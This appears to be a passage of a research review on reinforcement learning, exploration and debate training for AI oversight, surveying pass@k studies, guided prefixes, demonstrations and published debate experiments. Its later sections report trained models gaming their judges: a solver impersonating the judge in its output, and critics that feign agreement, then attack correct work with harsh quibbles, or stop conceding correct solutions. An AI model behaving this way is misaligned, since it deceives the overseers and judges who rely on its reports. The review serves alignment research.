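If reinforcement learning could only increase the frequency of responses the starting model can already produce, one could in principle tell from that model alone which honest arguments a debater might learn. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning is limited in this way. Most of the evidence comes from problems whose answers a program can check, where training is simpler than in debate.

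*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared starting models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

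Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but did not add new ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved problems that its own starting model could not.

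*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a similar result for short training runs. It examined 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the starting model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But it also found that longer training added a modest real improvement in reasoning.

Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model gave the trained model's solutions about the same average probability per token as its own more typical ones. But an average can hide a few decisive choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such choices by having a starting model write solutions and substituting the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the starting model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement in single-attempt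 accuracy on 120 competition problems. Just making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the improvement.

Four per cent of a typical solution in that experiment is about 250 tokens, and the starting model gave a different token a higher probability at each of those positions. Many of these choices may be stylistic, but the result shows how a model, like the critic with p = 0.5, can have each necessary choice available and still rarely make them all in one attempt.

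Several replies report that training can do more. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* (2025) argued that long enough training solves some problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this idea in a setting where they could inspect everything the model had learned. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters, using rules such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time was too long to fit within that limit.

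The starting model solved no problems from the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems from both groups within 16 attempts, although its training had included only easier ones. It had learned to combine rules, for example by rewriting "bae" directly as "a". This happened only if the original training text often showed several reductions in a row. A control model that saw reductions about as often, but less often in a row, did not develop the shortcuts in the same way.

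Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on the task of simplifying logical circuits. On four levels of problems that were too long for step-by-step solutions, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

The length limit was meant to make these problems hard, so the starting model may have been limited more by space than by ability. The shortcuts still matter for debate, because if our critic learned to merge its ten replies into five, each still right half the time, the coefficient would fall from 1,024 to 32. But a debate judge has to follow the merged steps and may need the smaller ones to do so, whereas the program in these experiments checked only the format and the final answer.

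The gains for models that use tools are less impressive. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave models 64 attempts at questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. The trained model solved 81 out of 100 and the starting model 77. On mathematics without tools, each solved 84. A difference of four questions is weak evidence of a new capability. *KARL* (2026) reports that its search agent's best result in two attempts beat the starting model's best in sixteen, but we can infer little from sixteen attempts about what the starting model would find in a thousand.

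The choice of training problems explains some of the disagreement. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a small model on a full set of mathematics problems, the share of test problems it solved within 128 attempts fell by 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points on three benchmarks. When they used only the hard problems, the changes were +1.1, −0.9 and +0.2 points. As that training continued, the model solved more of the problems its starting version had never solved but fewer of the easier ones, and its overall score fell. Tests made up mostly of familiar problems can therefore hide an expansion in what the model can solve that tests of unfamiliar problems would reveal.

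At least some of the narrowing comes from how GRPO reinforces success. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained with GRPO had the best single-attempt accuracy but fell below its starting model at 512 attempts on both benchmarks. A method that only makes wrong answers less likely, and never directly reinforces right ones, stayed above the starting model, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

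Whether training expands what a model can do was still disputed in late 2026. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey from February, called the question unresolved, and in October Zhang and colleagues still described it as debated. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account from November, flatly denies that training has this effect. Its evidence is a 14-billion-parameter model whose success rate in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, which is suggestive but not decisive.

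The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that standard training can't reinforce a response if the starting model gives it a probability of exactly zero. There is less disagreement about this extreme case, but language models give almost every response some probability. The practical question is how small that probability can be for training to still work.

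In a long debate, there is less difference between making a critic more reliable and giving it a new ability. If practice on shorter proofs raised the critic's chance of making each right move from 0.5 to 0.9, its chance of completing a forty-move line would rise from about one in 10¹² to 1.5%. Someone who tested it with 1,000 attempts before and after training would see what looked like a new ability, although the critic could already make each move. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a version of this view, in which training makes a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve and so lets it produce solutions that the starting model did not. The critic's prospects therefore depend on whether the same moves earn reward in some shorter debates, and on whether the interference that Qu and colleagues observed between easy and hard problems cancels the benefit.

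The judge also affects how small a success probability training can work with. An exact proof checker accepts every correct proof and rejects everything else, so a success rate of one in a million is usable if there is enough compute for a million attempts. With a judge who errs 10% of the time, those attempts would produce about 100,000 winning unsound arguments alongside the one sound one.

### Proof and persuasion come from the same text

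Pretraining text contains proofs and careful reviews, but also advertising, legal advocacy and quarrels between people who mainly wanted to win. A debater therefore starts out able to argue in several ways. Training compares these ways with each other, so how well the starting model can make the honest argument, relative to a plausible false one, affects the result.

Suppose a false objection takes three moves to present, and the judge believes it a quarter of the time when the critic presents it properly. The honest line takes ten moves and wins whenever the critic gets them all right. The critic tries both equally often and gets each move right with the same probability p. At p = 0.5, the false objection wins one time in 32 and the honest line one time in 1,024, so early training produces 32 wins with the false objection for each honest one. At p = 0.8, the two are almost level, at 13%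 and 11%. At p = 0.9, the honest line wins 35% of the time and the false objection 18%.

A generally better starting model helps the longer argument more, because the improvement multiplies over more moves. This is a reason to be optimistic about debate between stronger models, as long as the judge doesn't become easier to fool. But a better model is probably also better at bluffing. If the judge believed half of the false objections at p = 0.9, they would win 36% of the time and the honest line would no longer be ahead. Earlier fine-tuning can also favor false objections, since Wen and colleagues found that rewards based on human approval made wrong answers more convincing.

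Training can stop a model from starting a line of argument that it could still continue if given the opening. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution. Between an early and a late point in one training run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of all valid solutions that appeared in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%.

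The model had largely stopped trying some of the first operations, even though a solution from any opening earned the same reward. When Zhou and Li supplied a neglected first operation, the model's rate of finding a solution that began with it rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. At the early point in training, the same help had produced a rate of 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even as it started them less often. A critic that names the false step in one debate out of a hundred could likewise stop naming it, even while its replies were improving.

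## Demonstrations and partial solutions as a starting point

If the starting model almost never makes the winning honest argument, its developers can have it copy complete honest arguments before reinforcement learning begins, or start it partway through an honest argument and let it find the rest. Both methods require that someone already has an honest argument.

### Copying accepted proofs

In the simplest case, the verifier is provably very hard to fool. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to answer a question and then convince a fixed program that the answer is right. A human writes the program and proves that it rejects false answers with high probability, whatever the model does. The model therefore gets almost no reward for bluffing, and the difficulty lies in finding proofs.

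Amit and colleagues' first method, Transcript Learning, trains the model to reproduce the prover's side of exchanges that the verifier has accepted. Their second, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, has the model argue with the verifier without any examples and reinforces the exchanges that end in acceptance. This training doesn't change a model that never gets a proof accepted, so the second method needs a starting model that already succeeds reasonably often. They suggest using Transcript Learning to produce one.

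The running example shows how much a demonstration can add. If a single skill lies behind the critic's ten replies, an honest opening followed by reinforcement pushes that skill by 10 · p¹⁰ · (1 − p) on average, or about 0.005 at p = 0.5. Copying one complete honest line pushes it by 10 · (1 − p), which is 5. The factor p¹⁰ disappears because the critic no longer has to find the line before learning from it. (The version of Transcript Learning that Amit and colleagues analyse mathematically keeps this factor, since it weights each transcript by the probability the model already gives it. Ordinary imitation does not.)

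Amit and colleagues tested both methods on greatest common divisors, with a small model trained from scratch. To prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the model supplies 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. A common divisor that can be written this way must be the greatest one, so the verifier only has to do a little arithmetic.

A model trained only on answers was right 99.8% of the time. One trained on transcripts was right 98.8% of the time but could prove its answer only 60.3% of the time, another case of a model answering correctly more often than it can argue for its answer. Verifier feedback raised the share of proved answers to just under 80%, though the paper gives the starting point as 40%, 48% and 60% in different places. Training with feedback took four million updates and more than a month on one graphics processor, while a run of Transcript Learning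 took about 75 minutes.

Amit and colleagues got better results by adding the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the two numbers, to each transcript. The model learned to write these steps before its proof, and a simple program removed them before the proof went to the verifier. The share of proved answers rose to 96%. The model also proved answers for pairs on which the algorithm needs more steps than the examples contained, so it had learned more than how to carry out the steps it was shown. This suggests that a debater may learn more from a record of how someone found the winning replies than from the replies alone.

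### Starting partway through

A guided prefix is the opening part of a known good solution, given to the model so that it has to find only the rest. Suppose the critic with p = 0.5 receives the first six of its ten replies. Its chance of completing the honest line rises from 0.1% to 6%, and the chance that a group of 16 debates contains an honest win rises from 1.6% to 64%. If the judge errs 10% of the time, the honest share of the critic's wins rises from less than 1% to more than a third.

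Practice from this point improves the last four replies. If each reply is a separate skill, the critic's success rate on each of the first six stays at 0.5. Once it has mastered the last four, it completes one unaided debate in 64 instead of one in 1,024, and 22% of groups contain an honest win. Prefixes also let the critic keep practicing the later honest replies when it has mostly stopped opening honestly, because the prefix supplies the opening.

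Qu and colleagues tested guided prefixes on mathematics problems that their starting model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They cut each human solution at several evenly spaced points and chose the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trained on equal numbers of guided and unguided prompts. The updates reinforced only the text the model wrote, not the human opening.

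After ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems, the model solved 32.9% of them within 16 attempts. Adding prefixes during training raised this to 42.5%, but single-attempt accuracy rose only from 13.6% to 15.5%. Prefixes helped more when the training set also contained about a thousand easy problems, raising single-attempt accuracy on the hard ones from 2.2% to 14.0%. The method therefore removed most of the damage from ray interference.

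Training the model to copy the human solutions in full worked badly. The resulting model solved 2.0% of the hard problems in one attempt, and its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from the starting model's 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues found no good stopping point for this kind of training. After many passes over the solutions, the model had memorised them and hardly varied its answers. After fewer passes, its writing was erratic, in neither its own style nor the human one. Reinforcement learning from a model trained this way solved practically no more hard problems than reinforcement learning from the original model.

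Copying probably worked for greatest common divisors because that model had no existing way of reasoning to disrupt, and a single algorithm had produced all its examples in the same format. A debater starts as a capable language model that already has ways of reasoning.

Imitation before reinforcement learning carries a further risk when a false argument competes with the honest one. Suppose demonstrations teach the critic to name the false step but leave its replies at p = 0.8, below the 0.933 threshold. Reinforcement learning will then start to undo what the demonstrations taught, unless the replies improve quickly enough.

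### Why the skill carries over

The model in Qu and colleagues' experiment never learned to write the openings it was given, yet practicing with them helped it solve problems without them. Their explanation is that reasoning models return to earlier steps to restate them, check them and try again, so a guided attempt often passes through positions close to the start of the problem. An unaided attempt can reach those positions too, and the model has already learned from guided practice how to continue from them.

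To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or mention any part of the opening. The model then solved more problems with guidance but fewer without it, as the explanation predicts. Its unaided solutions also no longer resembled the guided ones.

The result makes prefixes look somewhat less promising for debate. A critic can go over the supplied replies in private reasoning, but it can't redo six speeches. If transfer depends on revisiting the start, a critic that can reason privately should benefit more from a supplied opening than one that writes only its public speeches.

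### Adjusting the help and taking it away

Qu and colleagues fixed each prefix before training, so as the model improves, the prefix reveals more than the model needs. For the critic to complete the honest line about half the time, the prefix must supply nine of the ten replies at p = 0.5, seven at p = 0.8 and four at p = 0.9.

Beliaev adjusts the prefix length during training. Every ten updates, a controller compares the recent success rate with 50% and lengthens or shortens the prefixes for all problems together. Harder problems get somewhat longer prefixes. Over the last fifth of training, the prefixes shrink to zero. A model with 1.7 billion parameters then solved 48.2% of new hard problems unaided, compared with 30.1% after ordinary training with the same compute and 36.2% with prefixes of fixed length. In a single attempt, it also solved about 17% of the problems it had failed in all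 16 attempts before training.

The advantage over ordinary training was 22 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 9 points for one with 4 billion. Beliaev also points out that a model may learn less from solving the last part of a problem 50% of the time than from solving the whole problem 50% of the time, because in the first case it practises only the last part.

Another approach uses the human solution as a hint for writing new demonstrations. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed a model the first 80% of a solution and asked it to solve the problem from the beginning in its own way. They kept the correct results, added correct solutions that the model had found without hints, and fine-tuned it on both before starting reinforcement learning. In 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 5.9% of all the problems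 only with a hint and another 3.6% only without one.

After reinforcement learning, the benefit was a modest 2.9, 1.1 and 0.5 points on three competition tests. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions again gave much worse results, both before and after reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues had also tried a compromise. They fine-tuned a model on human openings followed by its own correct continuations, but it solved only 5.1% of their hard problems in one attempt. Wu and colleagues' method may have worked better because their model never had to copy human text.

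*When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that intervenes only when every attempt in a group fails. A teacher model that can see the solution then helps the student write one more attempt. At each step, both models list likely next tokens, and the student samples from the tokens that appear on both lists, in proportion to its own probabilities. The teacher's list grows until the shared tokens account for a set share of the student's probability. If they never do, the student chooses without the teacher. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the failures, so the student has a success to learn from.

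This rescued up to 80% of the failed groups. It would suit the critic with p = 0.5 well, because the right reply is always among those the critic is likely to give, and the teacher only has to remove the wrong ones. Most of the gain was lost when the teacher wrote the attempt by itself. That version averaged 33.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 37.2% for the joint method and 32.7% for ordinary training.

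| Method | Help during training | Result without the help | Result with the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Fixed opening of a human solution | 32.9% of hard training problems in 16 attempts | 42.5% |
| Beliaev | Opening of varying length, later withdrawn | 30.1% of new hard problems in one attempt | 48.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Hints for writing demonstrations beforehand | 55.8% average on three competition tests | 57.3% |
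| Wang and colleagues | Teacher's shortlist after a group fails | 27.9% average on six tests | 32.0% |

The models and tests differ, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable between rows.

Wang and colleagues argue that prefixes make a model dependent on help, because it learns to continue from positions it can't reach alone. In their experiments, a method that trains on expert openings did worse than ordinary training with a 4-billion-parameter model and about as well with an 8-billion-parameter one. Beliaev found that a version of the same method beat ordinary training by almost seven points. Dependence is a risk, but the models trained by Qu and colleagues and by Beliaev kept their gains after the help was removed. In both cases, training had included attempts without prefixes.

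All these experiments used problems whose answers a program can check. Two of the methods would not work as intended if a judge's verdict replaced the program. A critic that wins half its debates by bluffing already has the success rate that Beliaev's controller targets, so the controller would give it no help. Wang and colleagues' teacher would also rarely help, because the critic would rarely lose every debate in a group. A developer would need another measure of honest success, such as whether the critic named a step known to be false.

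### An opponent who leaves the script

A demonstration records one path through a debate, but the opponent can depart from that path. For example, after six recorded exchanges, the defender may offer a rebuttal that isn't in the record, and the critic's recorded seventh reply won't answer it.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, ask what recorded games must contain for a learner to work out an equilibrium from them. They prove that records of equilibrium play are not enough in a game between two opponents, although records of the best strategy can be enough for a learner with no opponent.

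In the counterexample, each player makes one choice. For example, a critic might choose between two objections, and a defender between two replies. The table shows the critic's reward, which the defender tries to keep low.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objection A | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Objection B | 0 or 1, never recorded | 0.75 |

The records cover every combination except objection B met by reply 1. If that combination pays the critic 0, the equilibrium is objection A with reply 1. If it pays 1, the equilibrium is objection B with reply 2. The records contain both equilibria, but the records fit both games equally well, so more of the same kind won't help. Whatever strategies the learner settles on, in one of the two games the players could still gain at least 0.25 between them by switching. The argument also works when the defender hears the objection before choosing a reply, as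 in a debate.

According to Cui and Du, the records must show each side's equilibrium strategy against everything the other side might do. They give an algorithm that learns from such records and prove that no weaker condition is enough in general. If honest play is the equilibrium, the demonstrations must show an honest critic answering every kind of dishonest defender and an honest defender answering every kind of dishonest critic, but they don't need to include debates in which both sides are dishonest.

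Cui and Du's learner can see the rewards in the records, whereas imitation alone uses only the moves. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that imitation alone can leave a player exploitable even after unlimited recordings of equilibrium play. The follow-up, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025), shows that the opponent's bad moves matter too. In its example, the second player can steer the game into a quiet position or a contested one. Entering the contested position is a mistake against an expert, so expert recordings never show how to play there. The same move can therefore win against a learner that has only copied those recordings.

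A defender in a debate might deny a definition that both players had accepted. An expert critic would then win easily, so expert defenders don't try it, and a critic trained on their debates never sees how to respond. Demonstrations of honest argument therefore need to include replies to both crude and clever dishonesty.

These proofs concern learners that cannot generalize from one position to another. A language model trained on refutations of ten evasions can often refute an eleventh, so the gap is probably smaller in practice. Reinforcement learning also continues after the demonstrations, against an opponent that may try new evasions. But the critic then has to find its answers by sampling, which is the difficulty the demonstrations were meant to remove.

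An expert who answers questions during training can fill the gaps in recorded demonstrations. Freihaut and colleagues give an algorithm that first practises reaching as many positions as it can, then asks the expert what to do in them. The number of questions it needs doesn't depend on how well the recordings covered the game. That number grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the target exploitability, compared with 1/ε⁸ for their previous method.

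The bound also grows with the cube of the number of positions, and a debate has many positions. If the defender has three plausible rebuttals at each of ten turns, an honest critic must be ready for 3¹⁰ = 59,049 exchanges, which is too many for anyone to write out. An expert on call could at least concentrate on the rebuttals that the current defender gives.

### Who can write the honest side

Human debaters are the obvious source of demonstrations. They can provide transcripts and answer new rebuttals as they come up, but they can demonstrate only the refutations they can find. If an obfuscated argument defeats them, a critic trained on the transcript learns a losing response. The mathematics experiments also suggest using human transcripts as openings or hints, not as text for the model to copy.

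For arguments beyond human skill, a developer can work backwards. Amit and colleagues give an example from cryptography, where one may need a large prime p and the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is generally hard, but it is much easier to multiply some chosen primes together, add one, and test whether the result is prime, trying again if it isn't.

Planting a flaw in a proof works the same way. The developer takes a long proof that a proof checker has accepted and replaces one statement with a false one. The developer then knows which step is wrong without searching, and can use the original step to show what should be there. This provides the critic's opening and some material for its replies, even if no human could have found the flaw. Unaltered proofs can provide the defender's side, since any claim that they contain an error is false.

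Amit and colleagues warn that models trained on examples made backwards may learn quirks of the process that made them. For example, when a flaw is planted in a proof by replacing a true statement with a false one, the later steps clash with the false statement because they were written to follow from the true one. In a proof with a natural mistake, the later steps usually build on the mistake. A critic trained on planted flaws could therefore learn to look for the clash and miss real errors. Amit and colleagues recommend generating examples in varied ways and testing on examples from elsewhere. A developer could also have a model rewrite the steps after the altered one, so that the error spreads as a natural one would.

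Collecting demonstrations takes even less effort when the questions have known answers. The developer lets the model debate these questions and fine-tunes it on the debates that the correct side won. But the correct side can win with a bad argument. For the critic with p = 0.5 and a judge that errs 10% of the time, more than 99% of these "demonstrations" would show bad arguments that happened to win.

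With planted flaws, a program could make this filter stricter by discarding any debate in which the critic names the wrong step. Planted flaws could also be combined with Wang and colleagues' method. A teacher that is told where the flaw was planted and what the original step was could guide the critic's replies without being a better debater than the critic, though it would still need enough skill to turn that knowledge into sound replies.

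### What is known about transfer

Such demonstrations are useful only if the skill carries over to flaws that nobody planted and questions that nobody can answer. The evidence so far comes from easier kinds of transfer. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics and tested them on difficult science questions. Their smaller model scored 37.7%, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, raised the share of training problems solved in 64 attempts from 68.6% to 72.5%, but improved scores on outside tests by only about a point. Both experiments relied on exact answers for training. Neither tested whether a model that learned to expose planted errors could expose natural ones, or whether it could convince a judge who didn't know the answer.

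Practice on planted flaws could help even if the skill transfers only partly to natural ones. Suppose practice raises the critic's chance of each right reply to 0.8 on planted flaws but only to 0.65 on natural ones. Its chance of completing the honest line on a natural flaw would still rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, and about 19% of groups of 16 debates would contain an honest win. That is enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the honest line if no other strategy wins more often. Against a bluff that wins half its debates, the critic would still need either a better judge or supplied openings until its chance of each right reply reached 0.933.

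## What happened when debaters and provers were trained

In the main published training runs, players exchange between one and a handful of messages, usually about a problem with a known answer. These exchanges are much shorter than the dispute over the long proof, but they still show what happens to honest arguments when a judge or verifier sets the reward. Training can discover an honest way of winning, strengthen one the starting model already had, or miss one that exists.

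### Early runs with one or two messages

Anil and colleagues' second experiment is a clear case of discovery. A prover saw a ten-by-ten image of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and had to convince a verifier that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so the prover had to tell it where to look. Both networks started untrained, and they learned a protocol in which the prover sent the position of the plus. If the plus was red, the prover pointed to whatever patch looked most convincing, and the verifier rejected the image. When Anil and colleagues optimised messages directly against the frozen verifier, 99% of the images it accepted still had a blue plus. But the prover could find the plus by chance, because a three-by-three plus fits into such an image in only 64 places, and random pointing would often be right for at least one image in a batch.

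In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to school-level word problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. The prover wrote one solution, and a verifier pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute scored it. The same prover played a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for wrong ones that did. Each round began by training a new verifier on earlier solutions, including the sneaky ones.

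Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the sneaky prover needed more training to find errors that the verifier would accept. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work. But training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily simulate the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

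The reward depended on the true answers throughout, and the helpful prover lost reward for a convincing wrong solution, so the experiment doesn't test whether rewarding persuasion alone leads to honesty. The method also made the prover less accurate. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for a prover trained only to be correct. In their own smaller reproduction, the figures were 22.3% and 57.0%, while their separate solver and translator kept accuracy at 56.9%. They gave the sneaky translator the right answer because it would otherwise have had to solve each problem to avoid the correct solution.

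In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) left the true answers out of the debaters' reward. They first fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a small open model, on debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself about short stories that the judge could not read. Each player defended an assigned answer in two speeches. A GPT-4-Turbo model fine-tuned on human verdicts judged the debates, and each player's reward was the judge's final confidence in that player's answer. For each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training raised the probability of the one that led to the higher reward.

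The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. An earlier attempt to train debaters at Anthropic (2023) had not clearly improved accuracy. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as they had after fine-tuning. A model trained to argue alone also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. As training went on, the model quoted less and repeated itself more.

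Quotes from the story give the judge evidence, but Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation helped the judge. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read two sets of speeches whose writers had never seen each other's arguments. It did just as well when each side spoke only once and could not reply. Either the debaters had not learned to refute each other or the judge gained nothing from their refutations. Training had strengthened the habit of quoting, which was already in the demonstrations. It could not teach the model to choose the true side, because the rules assigned the sides.

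### A protocol that training missed

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) reports a result closer to a missed honest strategy. A verifier had to decide whether two small graphs, each with about ten points joined by lines, had the same structure. It was too weak to do this reliably alone, but it could pick a random point in one graph and ask a prover for the matching point in the other. When the verifier exchanged messages with a single prover, it learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly.

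Performance did not improve with two provers. In one version, both provers had the same goal, and the verifier could have ignored one of them and used the method that worked before. A winning protocol therefore existed, but ordinary reinforcement learning with ten random seeds did not find it. Performance also did not improve when two opposed provers debated. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that the method is harder to learn with more than one prover. In a fourth version, the verifier could not ask questions, so the method was impossible. The flat learning curves looked much alike whether or not the method was available.

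The second task was to decide whether a program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o played the provers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini played the verifiers. Training used expert iteration, which samples many exchanges, keeps the successful ones and fine-tunes the models on them. After eight rounds, every protocol did at least modestly better than a verifier trained alone, and the best improved accuracy by around 11%.

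In debate, however, the verifier began by accepting too few programs, and training made this worse. Suppose it accepts 20% of good programs and 10% of buggy ones. Out of 100 programs, half of them good, it correctly accepts 10 and correctly rejects 45. If training keeps only these 55 exchanges, only 18% of the examples are acceptances, although half of the programs are good, so the next verifier is trained mostly to reject. Hammond and Adam-Day countered this by replacing the verifier's guess with the true answer in some exchanges, and gradually phased out the replacements. Like demonstrations, the true answers supplied successes that the learner rarely produced by itself. The collapse mostly disappeared, and every protocol failed completely on fewer programs, with debate among those that improved most.

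### Debate before a weaker judge

The best evidence for debate training comes from Kenton and colleagues, who compared three ways of training their Gemini model on mathematics problems. In the first, a weaker, frozen judge read only the solution. In the second, the judge also read a critique. In the third, the model was rewarded for correct final answers, regardless of the judge.

On problems held out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost to the judge's errors, or about 45%.

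With the judge alone, the reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth as before. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so staying near the peak matters more than the 2 points suggest.

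The 45% figure is rough because it depends on a single run with true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, debate would have recovered 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate beats the judge alone, but concede that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning could have delayed some of the cheating. Slower learning probably doesn't explain all of the stability, since the researchers' comparisons of saved versions suggest that both players had stopped improving long before the run ended.

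The solver could already play honestly before training. Its starting model solved well over half the problems, so most groups of attempts probably contained a correct solution to reinforce. The gap between training with the judge and training on true answers measures how much the judge's errors hurt performance. It doesn't measure what exploration missed, because both runs sampled from the same starting model, and a solution that neither run tried doesn't affect the gap.

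### What the critics learned

In Kenton and colleagues' first attempts at debate, the critic wrote longer and longer speeches and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. They then told the critic to stay under a word limit and deducted reward for every word above it. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, and solvers reached similar accuracy under each. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but this did not lower the solver's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

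The 150-word limit also restricts honest critics. A subtle flaw may take more words than that to explain, and a critic that had to fit the ten replies about the long proof within the limit would have fifteen words for each. A developer who shortens speeches to protect the judge may therefore remove the winning honest argument from the game, in which case no amount of exploration would find it.

Even with the limit, the critics became less honest in one respect. One of the prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same as a critic prompted to attack. Some of its objections were sound, such as pointing out steps the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers.

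Training made concessions rarer because they received less reward than quibbles. When the solution is correct and the judge sees that it is, a critic that concedes gets no reward, whereas one whose quibble wins a single mistaken vote out of eight gets 0.125. The solver was right three times in four, so most critiques concerned correct solutions. Better exploration would not help, because training already sampled many concessions, and an honest critic of a correct solution gets less reward than a quibbling one when the judge sometimes errs.

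Wells and colleagues (2026) saw a more extreme version of this in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, on the harder problems in a public competition mathematics dataset. In one version of the game, the solver proposed a solution and the critic attacked it. In the other, the solver could then reply, and the critic had the last word. Each message could be up to 768 tokens long, several times Kenton and colleagues' highest word limit. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, or the same Qwen model as the players, and the judge's verdict was the only source of reward.

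With the weaker judge, both versions made the solver more accurate than training on the judge alone did, but less accurate than training on the true answers. This is the hoped-for order, but it comes from a single random seed. With the stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well, because from the start that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

The critics, meanwhile, learned to condemn solutions regardless of quality. In the four-message version with the weaker judge, the verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 updates, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic called solutions incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to begin by telling the judge that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer answer. The same behaviour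 developed more slowly with the stronger judge. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, because the critic speaks last and gains only if the judge rejects the solution.

Even as the verdicts got worse, the solver kept improving because it learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, most correct solutions are rejected, but they still earn 0.15 more reward on average than wrong ones, so training favours them. The solver would stop learning only if the critic drove both acceptance rates to the same level. Until then, a developer who plans to use only the solver may not mind a dishonest critic.

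It is less clear how much the solver discovered. Kenton and colleagues say the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to solve familiar kinds of problems with shorter reasoning.

### Rebuttals and trained opponents

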